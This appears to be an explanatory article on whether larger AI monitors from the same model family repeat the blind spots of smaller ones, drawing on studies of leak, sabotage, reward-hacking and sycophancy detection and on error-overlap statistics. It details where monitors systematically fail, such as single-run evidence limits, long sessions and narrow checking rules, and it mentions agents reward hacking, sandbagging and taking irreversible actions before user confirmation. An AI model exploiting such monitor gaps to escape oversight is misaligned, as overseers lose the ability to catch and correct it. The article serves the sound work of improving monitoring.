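# Whether a larger monitor from the same model family keeps the smaller one's blind spots

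## What a monitor's blind spot is, and what changes when the model is made larger

A monitor is an AI model that checks another model's work for problems. The work may be a final answer, a series of actions such as edits to a codebase, or a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Verifiers, judges and critics are also monitors in this sense, though researchers mostly use those terms when the job is grading answers rather than watching for misconduct. Developers use monitors because people cannot read everything a deployed system produces.

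How much a monitor catches depends partly on what it can read and partly on how capable it is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting, a monitor with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. When OpenAI tested many monitors on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones were generally better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better still when they reasoned for longer.

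If a monitor keeps missing things, the obvious remedy is a larger one. The most convenient choice usually comes from the same model family, meaning the models of different sizes that a developer releases as one line. The larger monitor could be much better overall and still miss one kind of failure nearly every time, just as the smaller one did. OpenAI's comparison would not show this, because it gives only an overall score, with no breakdown by type of failure.

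### Random and systematic misses

Two monitors can both miss 40% of failures but differ in which ones they miss. An erratic monitor has an independent 40% chance of missing any given failure each time it runs, while a consistent monitor misses the same 40% of failures every time. If each monitor runs three times on every case and a single detection is enough to raise an alarm, the erratic monitor's miss rate falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, but the consistent monitor's stays at 40%.

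Let q be the chance that the monitor misses a particular failure on one reading. The miss rate is the average of q over all failures, and after n independent readings it falls to the average of qⁿ. That average shrinks quickly if q is moderate for every failure, but failures with q equal to 1 are still missed however many readings there are. Repetition also increases false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound cases on one reading will flag about 14% over three independent readings. Majority voting keeps false alarms down but makes a miss more likely when q is above 50%. With three votes, a 40% chance of a miss falls to 35%, while a 90% chance rises to 97%.

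*ScreenHaystack* (2026) illustrates structured error outside monitoring. It tested models that locate targets on screenshots and found that their errors cluster in "blind zones" of the screen, which differ from model to model. When the researchers moved the same targets across the edge of a zone, with random shifts inside each region as a control, accuracy fell consistently across model families. Asking such a model again about a target in one of its blind zones is unlikely to help much.

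A second judge can miss the same flaw as the first. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) built a benchmark of 40 small scenarios in which an assistant states a personal detail and a monitor must decide whether it belongs to the user or has leaked from another customer. The reply alone was not supposed to reveal the answer, and two frontier language models, working independently as judges, certified all 40 scenarios as sound. A sign test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where the values could be meaningfully compared, so a monitor could beat chance by guessing on that basis. Neither judge had detected this pattern, and fixing it invalidated three of Xu's findings. This is one incident, and Xu did not run either judge repeatedly, but adding more judges of a similar kind may not prevent this sort of miss.

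### Why the false-alarm rate has to match

A monitor's miss rate is the share of real failures that it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. A blind spot is a describable category of failures that the monitor misses far more often than other failures, at the same false-alarm rate. A category is describable only if someone can tell whether a new failure belongs to it before the monitor reads that failure. Otherwise, "the failures that this monitor misses" would count as a category, and every monitor would have a blind spot by definition.

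A miss rate means little by itself, because a monitor that flags everything misses nothing. In a later, repaired set of cases from Xu, clean and leaking replies are statistically identical, so no monitor can tell them apart. The right response is to admit that, and Xu gave the monitors an explicit option to do so, but they used it only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks. Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies, and it must have blocked about 81% of the leaks as well, because the two kinds of reply have the same distribution. Sonnet therefore looks far better than Llama by miss rate (at most about 19% against 98%), although neither can detect a leak in these cases.

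Size can shift this balance too. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge whether answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions were correct. Larger verifiers rejected fewer correct answers, but the rate at which they accepted wrong ones changed inconsistently and often rose. (They call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive" and a rejected correct answer a "false negative"; in the terms above, these are a miss and a false alarm.) We can't tell from the raw rates whether a larger verifier with this pattern has lost some ability to spot errors or has simply become more lenient.

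An evaluator can avoid this problem by getting a score from each monitor instead of a yes or no. The score could be a stated probability, or the share of repeated readings that end in a flag. The evaluator then sets a separate threshold for each monitor so that both flag the same share of sound cases, say 5%, and compares what they miss in each category. Reasoning effort and the material shown to the monitors should also stay fixed, because both had a large effect on OpenAI's results.

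### What a family shares

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces called tokens, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Within each layer, several attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text.

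Qwen3, a family of open models from the Qwen team, is a convenient example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. It gives their layers and heads, and *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) supplies the widths of three of them:

| Model | Layers | Width | Width inside the feed-forward block | Query heads |
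|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 9,728 | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 | 17,408 | 40 |

From the smallest of these to the largest, the parameter count grows about 23-fold, width fivefold, and depth by less than half. In the same family, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B have the same number of layers and heads, so the extra parameters must come from width, while going from 14B to 32B adds 24 layers to the existing 40. Using a larger model can therefore mean different kinds of change even within a single family, which matters because depth and width may not lift the same limits (see "What a transformer cannot compute, and which kinds of growth help"). A larger model can also have fewer layers. According to the model list in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion-parameter one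 has 16 and is twice as wide.

The dense Qwen3 models share the same type of attention, method of encoding position, normalisation, tokenizer, and training corpus of about 36 trillion tokens. If two of them miss the same failures, any of these shared features could be responsible.

Qwen3's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, complicates the idea that a larger model inherits a smaller one's blind spots. The Qwen team put its flagship models through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It made the five smaller dense models largely by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The students first trained on the teachers' responses. Then they generated their own responses, and training moved their token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. So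 if Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B share a blind spot, the smaller model may have picked it up from a larger one.

Other families vary in other ways:

- Training data can grow with the model. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model of Google's Gemma 2 family, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. The small MPT models in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) went from 2.7 billion tokens at 125 million parameters to 15.3 billion at 760 million.
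- The attention design can change. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7B model uses multi-head attention with 32 key-value heads, while the 32B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share each of 8 key-value heads. The learning-rate schedule and batch size differ as well.
- Even the input encoder can change. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 31B model with a 550-million-parameter vision encoder and a 12B model with none, which feeds image patches almost directly into the language model. The same family contains a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. All of them share a tokenizer.

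If a 12B Gemma 4 monitor misses something in screenshots and the 31B catches it, the reason might be the extra parameters or a difference in the vision encoder. Knowing that both models are Gemma 4 doesn't tell us which.

In some families, much less changes besides size. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 1B model has half the 7B's layers (16 against 32), half its width (2,048 against 4,096) and half its heads, and the developers used the same post-training recipe for both. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) holds more constant. Its four research models, which range from 0.7B to 8B and follow the Llama 3 design, grow in width and depth but keep the same vocabulary, attention type and number of heads. Still, one model of each size is weak evidence. For its monitorability work, OpenAI trained a series of models with increasing depth and width, one run per size, and noted that the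 "medium" model fell off the trend, possibly because of variation between training runs.

The term "same family" covers both architecture and training. A blind spot that two models in a family share is not yet evidence of an architectural limit, because they were also trained on much the same data. If a blind spot disappears in the larger model, that is not yet evidence that the smaller one had too few parameters.

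### How strong a claim

The claim that a larger model keeps the smaller one's blind spots can mean anything from all of them surviving to only some surviving. The strongest version is false if the larger model clears up even one category of blind spot. The weakest is almost certainly true, because a monitor of any size will miss a failure that leaves no trace in its input. The interesting questions are which categories survive and how much damage they do.

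Another version of the claim is that the larger monitor's individual misses are nested in the smaller one's, so that the smaller model also missed nearly everything the larger one misses. The larger model could still clear up most blind spots, but it would not have new ones. If the misses are fully nested, running the small monitor beside the large one catches nothing extra.

None of these versions concerns the model being monitored. Whether a large monitor shares misses with a small one is often confused with whether a monitor shares errors with the model it monitors. Lu and colleagues studied the second question. They compared models judging their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families, and found that strong solvers were more prone to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family. (They counted raw and post-trained versions of a model as separate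 families, though definitions of the word vary.) That is a reason to worry about a Qwen model checking another Qwen model, but it doesn't establish that Qwen3-32B overlooks the same wrong answers as Qwen3-8B.

Two monitors from the same family can share a blind spot even when neither is related to the model they monitor. Suppose Qwen3-8B monitors a Llama model, and the operator replaces it with Qwen3-32B. If the larger model repeats the smaller one's misses, kinship with the monitored model can't explain them, because Qwen and Llama are different families. The operator can check the cause by keeping both monitors and changing the monitored model. Misses that come from resemblance to the monitored model should then shrink or move, while a gap common to the two monitors should stay where it was. A company that uses one family for both the monitors and the monitored model may have both kinds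 of miss.

### An invented example

For example, 1,000 real failures might consist of 600 of type A, 300 of type B and 100 of type C. A small monitor might miss 40% of A, 40% of B and 90% of C. A large one from the same family, set to the same false-alarm rate, might miss 5% of A, 10% of B and 90% of C.

| Failure type | Number | Missed by small monitor | Missed by large monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
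| A | 600 | 240 | 30 |
| B | 300 | 120 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 150 |

The larger monitor has two thirds fewer misses overall, but it misses type C as often as the small one did, so type C's share of the misses rises from 20% to 60%. The blind spot has also grown relative to type A. The small monitor missed C about twice as often as A, while the large one misses it 18 times as often.

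The total also depends on the mix of failures, which can change. If the monitored model changed so that 1,000 failures consisted of 300 A, 200 B and 500 C, the small monitor would miss 650 and the large one 485. The small monitor would then miss about a third more failures than the large one, instead of three times as many. The mix could shift this way by accident, or because someone used the monitor's verdicts to decide which behaviour to train away and so left type C untouched.

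The strongest version of the claim holds trivially in this example because C is the small monitor's only blind spot. The table doesn't show whether the misses are nested. Each monitor misses 90 of the same 100 type C failures, so at least 80 of those misses must be shared. The small monitor could also have missed all, some or none of the 60 failures that the large monitor misses in A and B, so the total overlap could be anything from 80 to 150.

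The two monitors can also share many misses simply because both have trouble with the same type of failure. If their misses were independent across all 1,000 failures, the expected overlap would be 67.5 (45% of 150). If they were independent within each type, it would be 105, and the increase would come only from type C, which is hard for both. An evaluator who ignored the types would compare 105 with 67.5 and might conclude that the large model repeats the small one's individual errors. Strictly speaking, then, inheritance means more overlap than chance and item difficulty explain, and measuring it takes care ("How far models of one family make the same errors").

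### Five reasons for a miss

The example leaves open why type C is hard, and whether a still larger sibling would help depends almost entirely on that. Xu splits a monitor's shortfall formally into parts, which the next section takes up. In plain terms there are five candidates:

- An information limit: the monitor's input does not contain the evidence, and if an earlier step deleted it, detection is "not hard, but impossible", as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) puts it.
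- A procedure limit: the evidence is there and the monitor could make the right check, but nothing leads it to do so.
- A training limit: the gap comes from what the model did or did not learn from its data, and retraining at the same size would remove it.
- A parametric limit: the model has too few parameters, and more of them, in the same design and with the same training, would remove the failure.
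- An architectural limit: the attention mechanism, depth, tokenizer or input encoder stands in the way, and the failure persists until the design changes.

Only the parametric limit is, by definition, overcome by increasing the model's size. The others can still disappear when an operator switches to a larger model in the same family, because that model may have more layers, more training data or a different encoder, or may perform a check that the smaller one never did.

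## Misses caused by missing evidence or a missing checking rule

A customer asks a shop's assistant which delivery address it has on file, and the assistant replies with an address in Leeds. The reply is fine if the customer lives there, but it is a leak if the address belongs to someone else. A monitor that reads only the request and the reply gets the same text in both cases, so a larger monitor would do no better than a small one. Detecting the leak requires more information, such as the customer's stored address. Another option is to run the request again with different data in the other customers' accounts. If the address in the reply changes, it depended on data that should not have affected it.

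Computer scientists call a property like this a 2-safety hyperproperty. It concerns how runs relate to each other, so showing a violation takes two runs, whereas one run is enough for an ordinary safety property such as "never delete a file without confirmation". Xu argues that sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and evaluation awareness (behaving differently under test) have the same form, but did not test either.

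Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a subtler example in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. A user lets a scheduling assistant share which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. The assistant might offer Tuesday when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Both days are free, so neither message is wrong by itself, but the choice of day can reveal what the busy slot is for.

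They prove that a monitor that sees only one run at a time can't reliably catch this. The policy requires that if two runs match in everything the user authorised, they also disclose the same things. Any run matches itself, so every run complies when taken alone, and flagging it is a false alarm. A monitor that never raises false alarms therefore can't flag anything, whatever model it uses. It could catch some violations by accepting false alarms, for example by blocking every message the assistant sends after reading private entries, but this would also block many harmless messages.

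In many cases, the evidence exists within one run, but the monitor doesn't get to see it. Pandey and colleagues also tested a live agent whose actions each passed a local check. In 22 of 60 runs, the actions together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that compared actions with the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that checked the actions in combination stopped all the failures. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used GPT-4o to watch o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. As in OpenAI's comparison, access to the chain of thought could help a great deal. In cases like these, a weaker monitor with the right material may beat a stronger one without it.

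### The ceiling on what one run can reveal

The zero-false-alarm result doesn't cover monitors that are allowed some errors. For these, Xu gives a bound on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of clean runs the monitor approves and the share of violations it blocks. A monitor that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%.

The bound depends on how different clean and violating runs look. Call the probability distribution of clean runs P₀ and that of violating runs P₁. The total-variation distance between them, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of runs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When there are only a few possible outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. An invented case for the shop's assistant:

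| The reply states | Clean runs | Leaking runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address in the shop's home country | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| An address abroad | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| A blood type | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 60 points, and TV is half that, or 0.3. The bound limits balanced accuracy to ½ + ½TV, which is 65% here. A monitor that approves home addresses and blocks everything else reaches this limit, because it approves 70% of clean runs and blocks 60% of leaks.

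Let A be the set of runs that the monitor approves. Its balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], or ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. TV is by definition the largest possible value of P₀(A) − P₁(A), so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of fixed monitors, so its balanced accuracy is an average of theirs and has the same limit.

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − TV. With a TV of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, any monitor misses at least 65% of leaks. With a TV of 0 and the same false-alarm rate, it misses at least 95%. These limits apply to a monitor of any size, however many times it reads the run, and only changing what the monitor sees can lower them.

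Nobody knows the TV for real leaks. It depends on what an assistant leaks and how often, so an operator can't look up the upper bound for a deployed monitor. The bound is most useful in an experiment that fixes TV in advance.

### Which part of the shortfall a larger model could reduce

Most monitors will fall short of the ceiling, and Xu separates the reasons. Take a class of monitors that share some background knowledge, and let TV_H be the largest difference between clean and violating runs that this knowledge lets them pick out. The shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy (BA) is then a sum of three terms:

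1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA)

Suppose that the monitors in the shop example don't know the shop's home country. They can still tell a blood type from an address, so TV_H is 0.2 and the best of them scores 60%. One that blocks only half of the replies with a blood type scores 55%. Its shortfall of 45 points breaks down as follows:

- Irreducible: 35 points. The run doesn't contain the evidence, and no monitor of any size can recover them from that run.
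- Knowledge: 5 points. The evidence is there, but recognising it takes a fact that these monitors lack. A larger model might have picked the fact up in training if it is public, such as the format of a tax number. It won't have learned which addresses belong to which customers.
- Utilisation: 5 points. The monitor has the evidence and the knowledge but doesn't use them. A larger model might, and so might the same model with a better instruction or more time to reason.

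The irreducible term is an information limit. The utilisation term could come from any of the other four causes, including too few parameters, so a large utilisation term does not by itself show that capability is irrelevant. The line between knowledge and utilisation depends on which class of monitors the analyst chooses. If a small model has never learned what a tax number looks like, but the analyst assumes that every monitor in the class knows, the model's ignorance counts as poor utilisation.

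In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compare a real monitor with an ideal one that reads the same chain of thought. They bound the accuracy the real monitor loses using its error in predicting the monitored model's output from the chain of thought and its error in judging that output. They call the prediction error an "information gap", although the monitor has the evidence and fails to interpret it. They say that greater monitor capacity, more computation at inference time or better prompting can reduce the judgement error, which they expect to be the larger of the two in current models. The prediction error disappears if the monitor is a copy of the monitored model, so a copy might do better than a larger model from the same family when the reasoning is in a private code.

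### How monitors did when the ceiling was known

In Xu's repaired benchmark, the TV is known exactly. Each of the 40 scenarios, or domains, has four interchangeable values for the personal detail. For each test, a program draws two different values and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the customer asking. A clean reply states that customer's value, and a leaking reply states the other one. The coin toss makes the TV 0 unless the program makes some leaks visible by taking the leaked value from another domain, as in "your delivery address is O+". The TV equals the share of leaks changed this way.

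Nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, served as monitors. At a TV of 0, all nine scored about 50%, which is the best possible score. At a TV of 1, every leaked value is of the wrong kind, and a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the domain's list scores 100%. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

Xu then added a rule to the prompt telling the monitor to check whether the stated value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested both with and without the rule, mean balanced accuracy at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to the ceiling. At a TV of 0, which served as a control, it went from 50.3% to 49.2%. An improvement there would have meant that the rule was giving away the answer.

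Most of this gap looks like a procedure limit, because the same models caught far more leaks once the prompt included the rule. However, the rule didn't only tell them what to look for. It also stated that a value of the wrong kind came from another customer and that the monitor should block it, while the original prompt asked only whether the session was "safe to release". Without the rule, a monitor might have noticed that "O+" is not an address and treated it as a harmless glitch. Explaining what the mismatch means is still a change of procedure, but a more capable model might work this out without the explanation.

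A second control isolates missing knowledge. The leaks are again perfectly separable in principle, but the sign of a leak is one value from the correct list, which the program chose in advance. Someone who knew that value would score 100%. The models scored 49.8%, and general knowledge about addresses would not have helped them.

### Crossing evidence with procedure

The remedy for leaks that a single run can't reveal is a second run. Xu tested whether detection depends on the second run itself or on the instruction to compare the runs. In a two-by-two design, the monitor was given a second, executed run or not, and an explicit comparison rule or not. The rule was to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs and approve it otherwise. A further test replaced the second run with the customer's true stored value.

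| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with the second run imagined |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The rule alone did not help, and extra reasoning did not make up for the lack of a real second run. Monitors that had to predict the second run usually repeated the value they had already seen, and their predictions matched the real second run only 1.2% of the time. When they predicted a different value, the rule required them to block, but they did so in only 15% of cases. Not blocking may have been reasonable, since the monitors had made up the discrepancy.

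On average, evidence alone helped, but much less than evidence and a rule together. Results varied widely between models, and with the true value but no rule, one scored 49% and another 89%. The better one evidently did most of the comparison without being told to. A larger model could remove a procedure limit in this way without anyone writing a rule, and an operator who saw only the improvement might wrongly conclude that the old monitor had been too small to do the check.

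Xu repeated the test on replies from a real caching bug in production server software. The bug let one customer's request retrieve another's cached value, although the leaked values still came from the synthetic lists. Balanced accuracy was 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule.

A monitor that re-runs requests has to compare something narrower than the full text, because an assistant that words its answers differently each time will make almost any two runs differ. When monitors compared only the stated value, balanced accuracy was 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight. Two runs are sometimes too few because both can happen to draw the same leaked value. If the leak instead shifts the probabilities of replies by a small amount ε, the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², so a shift of 10 percentage points would take on the order of 100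 runs.

*CascadeLedger* (2026) describes a way to control for random variation, though in systems that pass a query between several models. Its auditor keeps the visible state and the random seed fixed and changes one hidden input at a time, such as the output of a verifier the system hasn't yet consulted. If the system then acts differently, it must have used information it wasn't supposed to have. This requires control of the seed, which an outside monitor often doesn't have.

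A comparison rule can also create a blind spot. Xu added a second personal detail to the replies, mentioned in passing, that might also leak. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks of that value but 1.4% of leaks in the passing detail. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks in the passing detail but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. A larger model that followed the narrow rule exactly would have the same blind spot. GPT-4o did not apply the broad rule literally, so it flagged only 6% of clean replies but still caught 40% of the leaks in the passing detail.

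### How far "not capability" holds

According to the subtitle of Xu's paper, what monitors miss "is not capability". This is a theorem when TV is 0, and it also applies to future models. The case for it is much weaker when the evidence is present.

Part of the argument is that the size of a model's gap at a TV of 1 showed no detectable relationship with its capability. The rank correlation was 0.15, but nine models are too few to estimate it precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.6 to 0.75, which is compatible with a strong tendency for more capable models to do either better or worse. Xu acknowledges that a sample this small can detect only large effects, and withdrew an earlier claim that the gap was independent of capability after seeing how much the added rule helped. Even with the rule, 16.2 points of the gap remained, and Xu leaves open whether capability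 explains them.

Two features of the setup could also hide the effect of capability. First, the monitors had to give a verdict within 40 tokens, which left almost no room to reason, and OpenAI's earlier comparison found that longer reasoning improves monitors. Second, the monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. Several of the strongest models did badly because they gave nearly the same verdict every time, and their results might have been quite different if they had given scores and been compared at the same false-alarm rate.

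The nine models in the experiment also come from several developers rather than one family, so differences in size are mixed up with differences in training. The closest match to a small and a large model from one family is GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and their results on a second task run counter to the subtitle. The task was to detect sycophancy, here meaning that an assistant's verdict on a claim follows the user's stated opinion. The second run reverses that opinion, and an honest assistant's verdict stays the same. Given both runs but no checking rule, GPT-4o-mini scored 49% and GPT-4o scored 99%. With the rule, they scored 50% and 89%.

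GPT-4o-mini still scored at chance when it had the evidence and the procedure, while its sibling did well. This looks like a training or parametric limit, though one pair of models isn't enough to tell which. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on the leak task with the same kind of help, so its failure wasn't a general inability to compare two runs. Session length also caused misses on the leak task. Even with both runs and the rule, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of balanced accuracy as sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, while the other five models held steady or improved.

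This is a single-author preprint, most of its tasks are synthetic, and its models are no longer current. One added instruction changed the results so much that other wordings might change them again.

### Evidence from newer work

No one appears to have directly repeated Xu's experiment with 2026 models. Pandey and colleagues ran the nearest independent check, using a solver without a language model to construct pairs of runs that break a policy only when taken together. Nine language models judged the actions one at a time and almost always approved them, blocking them about as often as a harmless control. The same models flagged the violation when they saw both runs. This supports the claim about missing evidence, which the theory had already established. We can't learn much from it about monitors that have the evidence and fail to use it.

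*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, is a good test of that. Its developers gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each agent's work and the grading program's source code, which contained the exact rules. Gemini missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program's checks caught, such as an irreversible action taken before the user confirmed it. Adding the server's complete audit logs made no difference. Gemini missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean cases. Human reviewers who didn't know which system had flagged what agreed that all 12 violations were real.

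The judge had both the evidence and a written rule, so it is hard to blame these misses on a lack of either. The developers attribute them to the model's failure to apply a rule consistently over a long context. A larger Gemini might do this reliably, but they ran this comparison with only one judge. A program is the obvious remedy for rules that it can execute. However, the 27 cases are the ones that the program flagged, so the comparison can't show what the program missed.

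*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often detect sabotage better when they have access to less of the agent's reasoning and actions.

The most relevant new results on models from one family come from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which asked monitors to find decisions by coding agents that a user ought to check. The monitors included GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker and a stronger tier of one release, presumably of different sizes. Sol did much better than Luna on all three measures at finding behaviour that the requirements had left unspecified. On decisions that had drawn complaints from real users, both scored roughly 0.5 and were within 0.02 of each other on every measure. The test was designed to rule out missing evidence as the cause of these misses, since human reviewers had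 confirmed that the evidence was available before the complaint.

Sun and colleagues also tried reorganising the evidence, using a fixed program to group related actions and link them to their sources. On the decisions that drew complaints, Luna with the reorganised evidence slightly outscored Sol without it on all three measures. The differences are small and there are only 100 sessions, so this doesn't show that organisation matters more than size, but moving up a tier barely helped with this type of failure. On the unspecified behaviour, by contrast, Sol without the reorganisation did much better than Luna with it.

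How much a checking procedure helps may depend on the monitor. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a workshop study, compares five monitoring strategies across five models and two types of task. GPT-5 needed nothing beyond reading the agent's work directly. GPT-4o improved by 0.31 in AUC (the chance that a monitor scores a random failure as more suspicious than a random sound case) with "blind debate", in which the judge reads only the debaters' arguments. GPT-4o-mini gained less than that with any strategy. If the true differences are small, picking the best of five strategies for each model and task will produce different winners by chance, so the claim that every monitor needs its own strategy deserves some caution. Still, 0.31 is a large gain, and GPT-4o-mini's weak response is consistent with its failure on the sycophancy task. An operator who moves from a small monitor to a larger one from the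 same family should probably test the checking procedure again, because instructions that suited the old monitor may not help the new one, or may make it perform worse.

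## How far models of one family make the same errors

An operator can run a larger monitor and a smaller one from the same family on the same failures, then compare their verdicts case by case to see whether the larger one misses only failures that the smaller one also misses. Researchers have often compared language models this way, though mostly on exam questions rather than monitoring. The usual measures of overlap in errors can also mislead when one model is much more accurate than the other.

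### Measures of overlap

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong. It is a flawed measure of shared errors because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. Two such models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. At 50% accuracy, they would agree on only 50%.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Error consistency, or k, is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that is possible:

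k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A k of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a k of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that k counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Their alternative, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers:

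1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Take p̄₁ and p̄₂, the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. With m options per question, the expected agreement is p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1), on the assumption that unrelated models would spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.
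3. Put both figures into the formula for k.

A monitor reading a real failure can be wrong only by accepting it, so CAPA is the same as k for yes-or-no verdicts. When calculated from probabilities, CAPA also separates the erratic monitor from the consistent one in the earlier example. The consistent monitor has a CAPA of 1 with a copy of itself, while the erratic one has a CAPA of 0 because a miss by one copy doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. A low CAPA between two monitors from the same family may therefore mean only that one of them is erratic.

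Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This helps detect shared misconceptions, but it is no use for yes-or-no verdicts, because two monitors that miss the same failure always agree. It also leaves out how often both models are wrong together. Other studies use the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of errors that two models share by the number that either of them makes.

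### Why complete inheritance can look moderate

Suppose the small monitor misses 30 of 100 failures and the large one misses 10, all among those 30.

| | Large monitor catches | Large monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitor catches | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Small monitor misses | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The monitors agree on 80 of the 100 failures, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. That gives a k of 0.14/0.34, or 0.41, which looks like a moderate overlap. Yet inheritance is complete, because the small monitor also misses every failure that the large one misses.

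A monitor with 30 misses and one with 10 must disagree on at least 20 failures, so k can't be higher than 0.41 here. This limit falls as the gap in accuracy widens. If the large monitor missed only 3 failures, all of them among the small one's 30, k would be about 0.13. A researcher who compared a small monitor with ever larger siblings could see k fall steadily and conclude that the larger monitors' misses were less often inherited, even if the small monitor had also missed every one of those failures.

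It helps to compare this with two monitors that miss 30 failures each and share 20 of them:

| | 30 and 10 misses, fully nested | 30 misses each, 20 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| k | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Jaccard overlap | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the second monitor's misses that the first also missed | 100% | 67% |

Both k and the Jaccard overlap are higher for the pair on the right, even though a third of the second monitor's misses are new. Only the last row measures inheritance. By chance, the small monitor would have missed about 30% of the large one's misses, since it misses 30% of all failures. The probability that all ten of the large monitor's misses would fall among the small one's 30 by chance is about two in a million.

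This nested share is hard to measure for a good monitor because it misses few failures. If the large monitor misses only 3 of the 100 failures, all three will be among the small monitor's misses about 2.5% of the time by chance. Testing whether a strong monitor inherits the smaller one's blind spots may take thousands of failures.

The large monitor repeats 10 of the small one's 30 misses, or a third. This differs from the nested share, which is the fraction of the large monitor's misses that the small one also made. An upgrade could fix 95% of the small monitor's misses and still have a nested share of 100%, if it introduced no new ones.

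### Separating family from difficulty

Even if the small monitor missed every failure that the large one missed (a nested share of 100%), this would not prove that the family is responsible, because hard failures are hard for most monitors. Suppose that 20 of 100 failures are hard and 80 are easy. The small monitor misses all 20 hard ones and 10 easy ones. The large monitor misses 8 hard ones and 2 easy ones, and within each group its misses are unrelated to the small monitor's. Of the large monitor's 10 misses, the small monitor also misses all 8 hard ones and an average of 0.25 easy ones. The nested share is therefore about 83% even though the monitors share no quirk, compared with the 30% expected if the large monitor's misses were spread at random over all 100 failures.

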